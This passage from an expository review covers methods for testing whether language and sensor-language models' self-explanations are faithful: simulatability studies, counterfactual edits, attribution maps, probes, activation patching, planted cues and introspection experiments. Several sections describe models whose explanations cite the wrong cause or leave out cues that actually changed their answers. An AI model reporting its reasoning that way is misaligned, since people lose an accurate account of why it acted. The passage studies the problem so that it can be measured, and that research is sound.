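An observer may also ignore the explanation and answer the question directly. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that text classifiers would give. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had mislabelled, so an observer who always chose the correct label would score 50%. Yet with only the task description and the label names, observers scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes there. Adding explanations usually changed few of their predictions.

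Replacing label names with codes such as "Class_0" stops observers from answering directly, but an explanation can then help just by revealing which name belongs to each code. Poché and colleagues wrote sham explanations that revealed only this, and these beat every genuine explanation of the same type. The observers were fairly small models that didn't write out their reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

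Subtracting the observer's accuracy without explanations partly corrects for background knowledge. This knowledge raises accuracy both with and without explanations, so it can't create a gain by itself, although it can hide one. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the two observers with the best accuracy without explanations gained only about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also warn their observer not to assume that the model will answer correctly.

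Knowledge causes a different problem when the two questions differ too much, because the explanation may not include what the model believes about the second. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains its answer by comparing their weights. Predicting whether it thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing what it believes about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues therefore limited the differences to two features. In a separate experiment, the normalised gain fell as they allowed more differences.

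### Explanations that supply missing facts

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Three small models answered the questions. Some explanations were in the models' own words. Others quoted the part of the passage that most influenced the answer, which Hong and Roth found by altering parts of the passage. Attribution maps for sensor recordings can be made in a similar way. The observer, GPT-5-mini, had to predict each model's answer to a second question about the same passage.

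| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase, quoted | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Hong and Roth conclude that step-by-step reasoning gives the strongest signal about a model's behaviour. But their prompts show that the observer never received the passage, so an explanation that repeated parts of it also gave the observer facts it lacked. In one case, the reasoning mentioned that the passage contained nothing about an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asked when that office was founded. The observer could predict "not answerable" from that fact without learning how the model reasons.

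In one of Hong and Roth's controls, quoting a random sentence gave a gain of only 4.5 points for the Llama model, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence, so the choice of sentence clearly mattered. But in another, Llama's reasoning also helped the observer predict other models' answers, by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for its own answers. They accept that most of the benefit came from information about the task.

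Mayne and colleagues' results also count against a general preference for reasoning written before the answer. For the Qwen 3 models, explanations addressed to the user were more helpful than the raw reasoning traces, which were over five times as long.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

A model can also explain itself by naming a change that would have led to a different answer. This is called a counterfactual self-explanation, and the tester can check it by making the change.

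Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten text-only models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. Each model classified a film review or decided how two sentences were logically related. It then edited the text as little as possible, trying to change its own answer, and classified the edited version. The study measured faithfulness by how often the answer changed.

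Each doubling in model size improved results by about 12 percentage points. When the prompt required the model to first identify the key reasons for its answer, its edits stayed closer to the original text and overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked as important. But these edits changed the answer less often, so the explanations were less accurate about the model even though they looked more human.

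A model doesn't need much self-knowledge to write a successful edit. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" in a film review would change almost any model's answer, so a useful control would be to have a different model write the edits. The edit may also be larger than necessary. If the stair model's label would change whenever the step rate fell below 1.6 steps per second, its claim that the label would change below one step per second would pass the test but mislead users about where the boundary is.

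Predicting such changes is harder in ordinary conversations, where the causes are more varied. Karvonen and colleagues studied one case in which a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misread it in only 1 of 30. They then trained models to explain cases like this. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific predictions were often wrong.

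### Good predictions from the wrong cause

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well even if it gives the wrong cause. Suppose the stair model answers "walking upstairs" exactly when the forearm is tilted, but its explanation cites a strong push-off. In 90 of 100 ordinary recordings, either both features are present or neither is. An observer who believes the explanation will predict those 90 answers correctly.

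If the tester instead used only recordings with one feature and not the other, the same observer would get every prediction wrong. The result depends on which related inputs the tester chooses. Mayne and colleagues use real cases, which keeps the questions realistic but also preserves the correlations that let a wrong explanation succeed. Edited cases can break those correlations, but they may be unlike the model's training data.

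Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. By that definition, the push-off explanation is fairly faithful for ordinary recordings. Karvonen and colleagues are more cautious: they say their explanations are claims about behaviour, not about internal computation. An accurate summary of behaviour may be enough for a carer, but a developer can't use it to predict what will happen when the push-off and the tilt no longer occur together.

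Even a convincing explanation needs to be tested. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people predict how models would respond to altered inputs, and found that participants' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them.

### Running the test on recordings

No published study appears to have measured simulatability for a sensor-language model's own explanations. The closest is *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 explained forecasts that five separate forecasting programs made from short series of yearly figures. GPT-4 also acted as the observer that tried to predict each forecast.

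The explanations reduced the observer's error in every comparison. But in 13 of the 15 comparisons on the original series, an explanation written for a random forecast produced more than half of the reduction. GPT-4's explanations included a general analysis of the series, which probably helped regardless of the forecast. In a small study where people drew their own forecasts for 20 series, the explanations that had helped GPT-4 improved people's accuracy by 5%, and the others reduced it by 11%.

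For the stair model, the tester first has to decide what counts as a related recording. Changing two of the 600 readings would make no meaningful difference, so it makes more sense to change one or two measured features, such as step rate or forearm tilt. Each kind of change has its own difficulties:

| Change | How to make it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Slower steps | Stretch the recording in time | The same movement at half speed has a quarter of the acceleration, so the tester must shrink the movement signal too |
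| Weaker push-off | Shrink the peaks | The encoder's rescaling may undo part of the change |
| Different forearm tilt | Rotate the three axes together | Any averages typed into the prompt must change too |
| A different real recording | Find one from the same person with similar features | Features that nobody measured may also differ |

People can easily imagine a patient ten years older, but not how 600 acceleration readings would change if the forearm tilted another 20 degrees. Many language models also read raw signals poorly. If the observer can't read the recording, an explanation might help only because it describes the recording, as Hong and Roth's explanations supplied parts of the missing passage. To avoid this, the tester could give the observer the same table of measured features for both recordings, whether or not the observer also sees the explanation.

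The explanation also has to be specific enough to predict something. An observer can't tell from "a strong push-off" how weak the push-off would have to be to change the label. "If cadence fell below one step a second, the label would be 'walking'" gives a threshold to test. The tester can make versions of the recording at 1.4, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7 steps a second and see where the label changes. If it changes between 1.4 and 1.2, the explanation was correct that cadence matters but wrong about the threshold.

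A four-second recording is too short to check this threshold by counting peaks, because at 0.9 steps a second it would contain only three or four. The tester would need to measure the time between peaks or use a longer recording. As with erasure tests, the tester should also change features that the explanation doesn't mention, such as forearm tilt.

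## Comparing the explanation with the model's internal computation

The tests described so far change a recording, a question or a written trace, and compare the model's outputs before and after. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that such tests measure only self-consistency, which is how well a model's outputs agree with one another. A model might use some of its parameters to answer and others to explain. If both sets encoded the same facts about stairs, the model's explanations could match its answers without describing how it reached them.

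Researchers ran the existing faithfulness tests on 11 open language models and five text-only tasks, with 100 examples per task. On one task, 1% of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations counted as faithful under one test and 65% under another. GPT-2 scored either 0% or 100% on five of the six tests for that task, because edits hardly changed its output. These models are old, and the two LLaMA 2 scores came from different kinds of text. The 65% was for explanations written after the answer, and the 1% was for reasoning written before it. Still, readers need to know which test produced a figure such as "65% faithful" to interpret it.

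This criticism affects some claims more than others. Whatever we call it, a well-controlled erasure test still gives evidence about what caused the answer, but it doesn't show the steps inside the network.

Claims about those steps are hard to test because there is normally no record of the model's true reasons to compare them with. A camera can confirm that someone climbed the stairs, but it can't show how the model reached that answer. A researcher can save every number the network computes from the stair recording, but none of those numbers is labelled "step rate" or "push-off". As Parcalabescu and Frank point out, nobody knows how seven billion parameters combine to produce one answer. Each of the internal methods below recovers only part of the model's reasons.

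### Attribution maps for the answer and the explanation

An attribution map gives each reading a score for how much it contributed to an output. For the stair recording, the tester supplies the 600 readings and the model's score *s* for "walking upstairs", and gets back 600 numbers. Gradient methods measure how quickly *s* changes as a reading changes, and carry this back through the sensor tokens:

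∂*s*/∂*x*ₜ = Σ (∂*s*/∂*z*ₖ) × (∂*z*ₖ/∂*x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is a reading, *z*ₖ is a sensor token, and the sum runs over the tokens and their entries. The first factor measures how much the answer depends on the token, and the second measures how much the token depends on the reading.

The second factor matters more in some designs than in others. As Chen, Wu and colleagues describe in their study of Lapras, ChatTS makes each token from one patch of one channel, usually eight readings, without mixing in neighbouring patches, so a token's score applies to a known stretch of signal. SLIP-1B and the cross-attention version of OpenTSLM compress the whole recording into 64 tokens, so a high score for one token doesn't show where in the recording the evidence was.

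Attribution methods can disagree about the same answer. For the earlier invented model that needs only the peaks or the tilt, erasing one feature at a time gives the peaks a score of just 0.02. Shapley values, another common method, average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. The peaks raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.77 without the tilt, and from 0.78 to 0.80 with it:

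peaks = ½ × [(0.77 − 0.20) + (0.80 − 0.78)] = 0.295

The first method assigns 0.03 to the tilt, and the second assigns 0.305. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the first measures the effect of removing only the tilt, while the second divides the total effect of 0.60 between the two features.

Gradients can also be misleading when a feature is already strong. If a stronger push-off would make no difference, its gradient is zero, even though removing the push-off might change the label. A tester should therefore treat a map as a list of candidates and confirm the important ones by erasing them.

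Parcalabescu and Frank use Shapley values to compare how a model answers with how it explains. Their measure, CC-SHAP, calculates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the words of the explanation. It then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CC-SHAP = (*a* · *e*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*e*‖)

where *a* holds the contributions to the answer and *e* those to the explanation. In an invented case, the peaks, the tilt and the prompt contribute 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to the stair model's answer, but 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to its explanation. The score is then 0.23/0.54, or about 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1. On three of the text tasks, the models' average scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35.

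In later work on three models that accept images, Parcalabescu and Frank found that the image contributed more to the explanation than to the answer. Similarly, a sensor-language model might choose a label based on something other than the recording, then use the recording to describe peaks in its explanation.

A high CC-SHAP score still wouldn't establish that the explanation is true of the model, because CC-SHAP compares what influenced the words without checking what they mean. Suppose the model predicts "walking upstairs" from forearm tilt but has learned to write about regular peaks whenever it detects stairs. Tilt then drives both the label and the explanation, so the two lists match almost perfectly even though the explanation gives the wrong reason.

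Attention weights are cheaper to calculate than these maps, and researchers often report them instead. Chen, Wu and colleagues measured the share of attention that ChatTS-7B gave to the time series in one example:

| Training | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 2.95% | 11.18% | 0.72% |
| Written reasoning | 3.39% | 4.65% | 0.27% |
| Lapras | 17.35% | 6.54% | 1.21% |

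They take the figures as consistent with Lapras using the signal more directly than written reasoning does. That may be right, but in the middle layer the direct-answer model gave the signal the most attention. One example is also too few to compare training methods, and a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer.

### What probes can find in an encoder

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal states. A tester would use one to find out whether the stair model's sensor tokens still contain the step rate. The tester would collect the tokens for many recordings, measure the true step rate in each recording, and train the probe to predict the step rate from the tokens. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, the tokens contain the step rate.

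A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, can detect information that the model doesn't use in its prediction. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about language models. A failed probe is also ambiguous, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

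If nearly everyone in the sensor data climbs stairs at about two steps a second, a probe can predict the step rate just by detecting that someone is climbing stairs. The tester should therefore train and test the probe only on stair recordings, where only the rate differs. A probe trained on one activity may not work on others. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites a study in which probes for truthfulness worked across similar text tasks but failed on quite different ones.

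*CADENCE* (Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik, 2026) applies a related method to an encoder for 12-lead ECGs. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the encoder's internal states from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One of the 8,192 features, which the paper calls atoms, activates on a single early heartbeat but not on the normal beats around it.

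Across 16 diagnoses, the best atom for each in the encoder's last layer separated patients with and without the condition with an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best single number in the encoder's own state. This comparison somewhat favours the atoms, because there are over ten times as many of them to choose from. The gap was smaller between probes that could use all the atoms (0.946) and probes that could use the encoder's full state (0.929). The encoder clearly contains a lot of recognisable information about cardiology, and more of it in later layers, since the best atoms in the first layer averaged only 0.73.

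Duan and colleagues also tested the effect of removing atoms. They trained a linear predictor on the encoder's output, found the atom that contributed most to a diagnosis, and set its activity to zero in 80 ECGs. For left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, the predictor's score fell by 0.62. Removing a random atom, or one for a different condition, left the score unchanged.

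This is weaker evidence than it may appear. The predictor and the step that rebuilds the encoder's state are both linear, so removing the largest positive contribution has to lower the score. The drop of 0.62 in log-odds was also modest. It would lower a probability of 0.95 to about 0.91, so the diagnosis must have depended on much more than that atom. The researchers also trained the predictor themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how a language model attached to this encoder would use the atom.

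The features that are easiest to name may not be the ones a model depends on most. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, removed 392 features one at a time from Chronos-T5, a forecasting model, and each removal made the forecasts worse. The final encoder layer had the richest variety of recognisable features, but the largest effects came from removing features in the middle of the encoder, which detect abrupt changes. When more and more features were removed from the final layer together, the forecasts improved. An explanation based on the features that a probe found most easily in the final layer might therefore sound informative but omit the features that most affected the forecast.

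### Patching one recording into another

Activation patching tests whether the model uses an internal state. In the basic version, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the tester saves some of the numbers a network computes for one input, replaces the corresponding numbers with them while the network processes another input, and measures the change in the output.

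Suppose the stair model gives "walking upstairs" a probability of 0.80 for a stair recording and 0.12 for level walking. The tester copies one part of its internal state from the stair run into the level run, and the probability rises to 0.55. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

(0.55 − 0.12) / (0.80 − 0.12) = 0.63

This shows that the patched part carries information that favours stairs, but that information could be about peaks, tilt or anything else that differs between the recordings. Testing the explanation requires one pair of recordings with the same tilt but different peaks, and another pair with the same peaks but different tilt. If patching affects the model's output only for the second pair, the explanation's claim about peaks is probably wrong.

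In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) patched a small network that identifies which of nine speakers is in a short recording of Japanese vowels, with 97.57% accuracy. They took a recording that the network had misclassified, giving the true speaker a probability of only 10.72%, and copied in internal states from a recording of the same speaker that it had classified with near certainty.

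Attention heads are the units that move information between time steps. Replacing the outputs of all the heads in the first layer raised the true speaker's probability to at least 0.89. Replacing a single head in that layer raised it to about 0.79, a gain of 0.68. Replacing any single head in the later two layers raised it by at most 0.18. The researchers repeated the experiments on a second pair of recordings, but two pairs are limited evidence about the whole network.

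They then patched that head at each of its 25 time steps separately. The gains in probability added up to 0.43, compared with 0.68 from patching the whole head, so part of the effect must have come from time steps acting together. Patching two of the steps slightly lowered the probability.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) studied this problem in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, changing two places at once made the predicted interaction over ten times more visible than changing one at a time. Patching peaks and tilt separately can therefore miss an interaction, just as erasing them separately can.

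Patching also needs controls, because overwriting part of a network can disturb it in ways unrelated to what is being tested. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which traces how a misleading cue in a prompt affects language models, compared patching its chosen attention heads with patching random sets of heads. Patching eight random heads undid almost none of the cue's effect, with an average recovery of 0.02 to 0.05.

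Steps in two wrist recordings rarely fall at the same moments, so copying the state for the fifth patch could put the middle of one step where another is just beginning. The tester can line up the steps first, or patch the whole length of the recording without learning which moment mattered.

These three studies show that the methods work on time-series encoders, classifiers and forecasters, but none of them involved written explanations. To test a reason stated by a sensor-language model, such as "regular peaks", researchers would still have to decide which internal state corresponds to it and patch that state in the full system.

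### Planting a reason in advance

Researchers can make up for the missing record by training a model whose reason they already know. They could add a small, harmless pulse to the third axis of every stair recording in the training data and remove the other differences between stairs and level walking. A model trained on these recordings would have to rely on the pulse to tell the two apart. The researchers could then ask it why it answered "walking upstairs" and check whether its explanation mentions the third axis. They could also use the model to test the internal methods, because a good attribution map should give the pulse a high score.

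They would first have to confirm that the model uses the pulse, because a model doesn't always use the information available to it. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested five forecasting models on artificial data in which one channel was an exact, delayed copy of another. The history contained everything needed for a perfect forecast, and a simple regression recovered it almost exactly. Chronos-2 forecast much better with the second channel than without it, but the other four did about equally well either way.

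Some models also reacted to channels that added no information. Chronos-2's average error rose steadily as the researchers added exact duplicates of a useful channel. These models were not trained on the artificial data, so a model trained on a planted cue would be more likely to use it. But erasing the pulse and checking that the label changes takes little effort. Without that check, an explanation that doesn't mention the pulse might be correct, because the model may not have used it.

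A harder problem is that the training explanations influence which reason the model gives. If they mention the planted pulse, the model may cite it by imitation. If they describe regular peaks and never mention the pulse, training pushes the model to give the wrong reason. One solution is to plant several cues, include training explanations for only some of them, and test the model on the rest.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) planted cues in the question instead of in the training data. The researchers inserted a random word or a user's opinion into text questions for two models with about 8 billion parameters, then recorded whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. In one example, adding "secretly" to a sentence about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report could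 change the apparent motive from helping to taking credit, and a faithful explanation would then cite that word.

They scored the models by the correlation between influence and mention:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

| | Explanation mentions the cue | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cue changed the answer | *a* | *b* |
| Answer stayed the same | *c* | *d* |

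Suppose a cue changes 100 of 400 answers. If the explanations mention the cue in 30 of those 100 cases and in 90 of the other 300, the mention rate is 30% in both groups and φ is 0. If they mention it in 80 of the 100 and 30 of the 300, φ is about 0.68. The comparison needs the cases where the cue didn't change the answer, because otherwise a model could pass by mentioning every cue.

The models' scores were near zero before training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate mentions raised them to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset outside the training data. A score at that level can still leave a fifth of the real influences unmentioned, as in the invented figures. Skill with one kind of cue also transferred poorly to the other.

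They also trained models only to predict whether a cue had changed the answer, and the predictions had a correlation of over 0.66 with the truth. Yet these models still rarely mentioned the influential cues when asked to explain their answers. So a sensor-language model whose explanation leaves out the third axis may still have information about that axis's influence.

### Experiments on self-report

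Researchers have also tested whether language models have any access to their own internal states. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts. On simple tasks, a model predicted its own answers better than a second model did, even when the second had been trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues more recently compared two small models and found no such advantage. Predictions like these are also only indirect evidence, because the researchers did not examine the models' internal computation.

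Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed models' internal states directly. To get a pattern for a concept such as text in capital letters, he recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during a conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In the published example, Opus 4.1 reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept.

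Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and meets three other conditions. The report must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own earlier text. The model must also register something about the state before putting it into words, though the experiments support this last condition only indirectly. If a stair model always cited forearm tilt because its training explanations did, its explanations would be accurate whenever it relied on tilt. They would still fail the dependence condition, because the model would go on citing tilt after a tester patched it out.

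In another experiment, Lindsey made it appear that the model had written "bread" where the word made no sense. When asked about it, the model described the word as an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model described the word as intended. Its report depended on its internal state, as introspection requires, but it described an intention that Lindsey had put there. He also warns that extra details in these reports, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be invented.

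*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injections in open models and counted false reports, where a model claims to detect a concept that nobody injected. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B:

| Version | Detected a real injection | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before chat training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| After chat training | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| After chat training, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

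The base model often reported injections, but it did so just as often when there were none. After chat training, the model made no false reports but missed most of the injections. Removing an internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8%, but the model both detected and named the concept in only 24.1% of cases. The model used largely different mechanisms to detect that something was unusual and to name it.

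False reports also depended on the prompt's wording. Gemma and the larger Qwen3-235B made none with the standard prompt, but made some when the prompt described injections as "strong associations" or only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Wording matters for explanations too, because a user who asks a sensor model "why?" gives it no option of replying that it detects no reason.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models using the results of internal experiments as the correct answers. The models learned to describe what their internal features respond to, how patching would change an output, and which parts of the input influenced an answer. Models were better at explaining their own computations than other models were, including more capable ones. This gives some support to the idea that models have privileged access to their own computations,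 but they needed training on examples of such explanations to describe them this well.

### Would self-report reach the sensor encoder?

All these experiments changed or measured states inside a language model. If a sensor-language model has a separate encoder, the language part could reveal only what the sensor tokens carry, even if its introspection were perfect.

A tester could check whether the model can report changes in its encoder as well as in its language part by injecting the same feature into each. To make a pattern for a strong push-off, the tester would subtract the average internal state for weak push-offs from the average for strong ones. Adding this pattern inside the language part would repeat Lindsey's experiment with a sensor feature. Adding it inside the encoder would be a harder test, because any trace of the change would have to survive in the tokens passed to the language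 part.

If the model answered that the recording had a strong push-off, it might only be describing its altered input, just as it would describe a real one. To show introspection, it would have to distinguish the injected pattern from ordinary sensor evidence, for example by reporting that its internal state didn't match the readings typed in the prompt. Lindsey's models could distinguish injected concepts from the text they were reading at rates well above chance, but they received that text as ordinary words.

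Differences in training and size give further reason to expect little from current sensor models. In the OLMo family of open models, the ability to tell real injections from false ones first appeared when training compared better responses with worse ones, and imitating example responses did not produce it. OpenTSLM learned its explanations by imitation, although its language part may have had other training beforehand. Sensor-language models are also often far smaller than the models in these experiments. OpenTSLM-1B, for example, has less than a twentieth of Gemma's 27 billion parameters.

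### Checking text about internal states

Some tools translate the numbers in a model's internal states into words. *Patchscopes* (2024) inserts a state into a separate prompt that leads a language model to describe it. For a sensor model, such a tool might describe one sensor token as "regular peaks, about two a second".

A language model also wrote this description, so it could be wrong for the same reasons as the original explanation. If the token contains only a general sign of stairs, the tool might add regular peaks to its description because they are typical of stairs. Agreement between the description and the explanation would then show only that the tool and the sensor-language model had learned the same association.

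Duan and colleagues tested their descriptions in a way that avoids part of this problem. A language model wrote a description of each atom based on the stretches of ECG that activated it most, then used only that description to predict how strongly the atom would respond to other ECGs. Across 1,000 atoms, the typical rank correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.65, and only 2% of the descriptions scored zero or below. The researchers had already excluded atoms whose activity was too rare, weak or diffuse to describe fairly, leaving 2,991 of the 8,192, so the result covers the atoms that are easier to describe.

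A description with a correlation of 0.65 can still be wrong in important ways. For example, it might read "wide beats" when the atom responds only to wide beats that come early. That description would predict many responses correctly but mislead a doctor about a patient whose wide beats arrive on time. As when testing explanations of a whole model, testers should include beats that are wide or early but not both.

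Chen, Wu and colleagues gave much less evidence for the phrases they read from Lapras's six internal vectors. They judged the phrases consistent with the reference traces, but this resemblance shows only that the phrases are plausible.

Their own measurements suggest that the readable phrases also hide alternative words. The phrases came from always taking the most probable word, but in one example each vector's probability was spread as widely as if about 22 words were equally likely. A tester could check a phrase that mentions regular peaks by patching, which means replacing its vector with one from a recording that has irregular peaks. The phrase should then change, and the label should change too if the peaks contributed to it.

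## Training explanations to follow the evidence the model uses

Besides testing explanations after training, developers can base the explanations in the training text on evidence a model used. OpenTSLM's training rationales were not based on such evidence, because GPT-4o wrote them from a plot and a known answer. For TRACE-TS, Rastogi and colleagues estimated which parts of each recording an activity classifier relied on, then had a language model write about those parts.

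### From attribution map to written trace

The process starts with an ordinary activity classifier, which the paper calls the expert. TRACE-TS makes two attribution maps of the expert's output. Integrated Gradients changes the recording gradually from a neutral baseline to its real values and adds up the gradients along the way, while SHAP estimates Shapley values. TRACE-TS puts both scores on a common scale and combines them:

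A = √(IG × SHAP)

A reading that one method scores 0.9 and the other 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.30, where an ordinary average would give 0.50. The combined score is therefore high only when both methods give the reading a high score, though both can be wrong.

A program then selects up to ten high-scoring regions and lists each one's sensor channel, rough position in the recording ("early", "mid" and so on) and level of confidence. A large language model, the teacher, receives this list with the name of the activity and writes a reasoning trace with explicit links. For the stair recording, it might look like this:

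| Part | Text | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | Vertical acceleration, early: repeated sharp peaks | |
| Observation 2 | Vertical acceleration, late: repeated sharp peaks | |
| Observation 3 | Forward acceleration, throughout: stays at a raised level | |
| Inference 1 | The person is taking regular steps | Observations 1 and 2 |
| Inference 2 | The forearm stays tilted | Observation 3 |
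| Synthesis | Regular steps with a tilted forearm fit climbing with a hand on a banister | Inferences 1 and 2 |
| Activity | Walking upstairs | |

The links make the trace easier to check than a paragraph, because a reader who doubts the regular steps knows which two stretches of signal to look at.

A smaller language model, the student, learns to write these traces from the recording. A fixed encoder produces one vector for each channel, and a small network turns these vectors into eight sensor tokens. Training adjusts only this network and the cross-attention layers that connect the tokens to the text. After training, the student writes a trace and then a label without the expert, the attribution map or the teacher.

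TRACE-TS shows that a model can write a structured trace before its label and still classify well. It averaged 84.43% accuracy over seven sets of movement recordings, compared with 81.14% for the best plain classifier and 66.73% for SensorLLM, the best of the other language-model systems.

### What the teacher had to guess

The teacher's prompt contains importance scores but no sensor readings, yet it asks the teacher to describe what each sensor is doing, such as peaking or holding steady, without inventing patterns. The teacher cannot do this from the scores alone, because a high score early in the vertical-axis readings could come from a peak, a dip or an unusually still stretch.

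The teacher is given the activity label, so it can infer that walking produces peaks. For sitting and standing, the prompt requires the observations to reflect a lack of movement. So although the location in each observation comes from the expert's attribution map, the description of the signal comes largely from the label, as in OpenTSLM's training rationales.

These guesses may often be right. Five human experts rated the student's traces for 72 recordings, one for each activity in each dataset. The traces averaged 4.15 out of 5 for grounding, meaning that the signal supports the cited evidence, and 4.35 for logical soundness. The average grounding score ranged from 3.78 on PAMAP2, which has 52 channels, to 4.60 on UCI-HAR, which has nine.

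That is encouraging, but "repeated sharp peaks" would fit most recordings of someone walking. A control using traces from other recordings of the same activity would have been more informative, as it would have been in the cardiologists' review of OpenTSLM.

### Scoring a trace against the teacher's

Rastogi and colleagues score the student's traces against the teacher's with a measure called Semantic Node Match. Two observations can match only if they name the same channel and a language model judges their descriptions equivalent. A program then finds the pairing with the highest total score.

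Suppose the teacher wrote three observations and the student wrote two:

| Teacher | Student | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical acceleration: repeated peaks | Vertical acceleration: regular spikes | Yes |
| Forward acceleration: sharp rise | Sideways acceleration: sharp rise | No, wrong channel |
| Forward rotation: nearly flat | | No |

One of the student's two observations matches one of the teacher's three. The F1 score, which combines these two proportions (1/2 and 1/3), is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.40. Inferences are scored similarly. The synthesis score is the share of recordings on which the judge finds that the two versions agree.

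To test the measure, they compared the student's traces with altered versions of the teacher's. One version reworded the text but kept its claims and links. The other kept the wording but replaced the cited channels and links with false ones. The last three columns are Semantic Node Match scores, and all figures are percentages:

| Teacher's trace | BERTScore | METEOR | Observations | Inferences | Synthesis |
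|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.64 | 61.01 | 21.49 | 39.16 | 76.14 |
| Reworded | 95.08 | 56.38 | 22.50 | 37.88 | 75.22 |
| False links | 95.15 | 54.93 | 22.67 | 14.81 | 4.13 |

BERTScore fell slightly less for the false links than for the harmless rewording. METEOR, which gives higher scores for shared words, fell by similar amounts for both. Semantic Node Match is clearly better at detecting false links. Its measure of agreement on the synthesis hardly changed after rewording but fell from 76.14% to 4.13% with false links.

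However, the observation score rose slightly with the false links, which is puzzling because naming the wrong channel should make a match impossible. The alteration may have changed only the channels cited in later steps. If so, the experiment doesn't show whether the measure detects an observation assigned to the wrong sensor.

The student's traces were also identical in all three comparisons. The experiment shows that the measure can detect false links in a trace, but not that the links in the student's traces are true.

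### Whose evidence does the trace describe?

An explanation that perfectly matched the teacher's would still describe the evidence the expert used, which may not be what the student uses, because the student is a different model with a different encoder. If the expert relies on the peaks and the student relies on the tilt of the forearm, training teaches the student to cite the peaks.

The two models don't always reason alike. On the MHEALTH dataset, the type of classifier used as the expert was right 72.11% of the time by itself and TRACE-TS 98.17%, so they must have labeled at least 26% of the recordings differently. When the two disagree, the expert's reasons for its label can't fully explain the student's choice.

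Rastogi and colleagues point out that, on UCI-HAR, the student's attention to the sensor tokens resembles the expert's attribution map. But each of the eight tokens can combine information from every channel, so attention to a token doesn't identify a channel. An erasure test on the regions the student cites would be more direct.

Semantic Node Match would also give a low score to an explanation that accurately reports how the student reached a wrong answer. Averaged over four judges, the student's synthesis agreed with the teacher's for 88.7% of correct answers and only 14.8% of wrong ones. The observation scores were much closer, at 30.8% and 26.3%. The paper concludes that reasoning fails mainly when the student combines its observations. A simpler explanation is that the teacher's synthesis always supports the correct activity, so a student's synthesis that supports a wrong answer will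 nearly always disagree with it.

In one of the paper's examples, someone opened a door, but the student described a twisting trunk and a forceful arm movement and concluded that the person was closing one. The paper acknowledges that this reasoning could be well grounded, because the same push can open or close a door depending on which side the person is on. The trace might also accurately explain why the student made the mistake, but it would still conflict with a synthesis that argued for opening the door.

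### Does the label depend on the trace?

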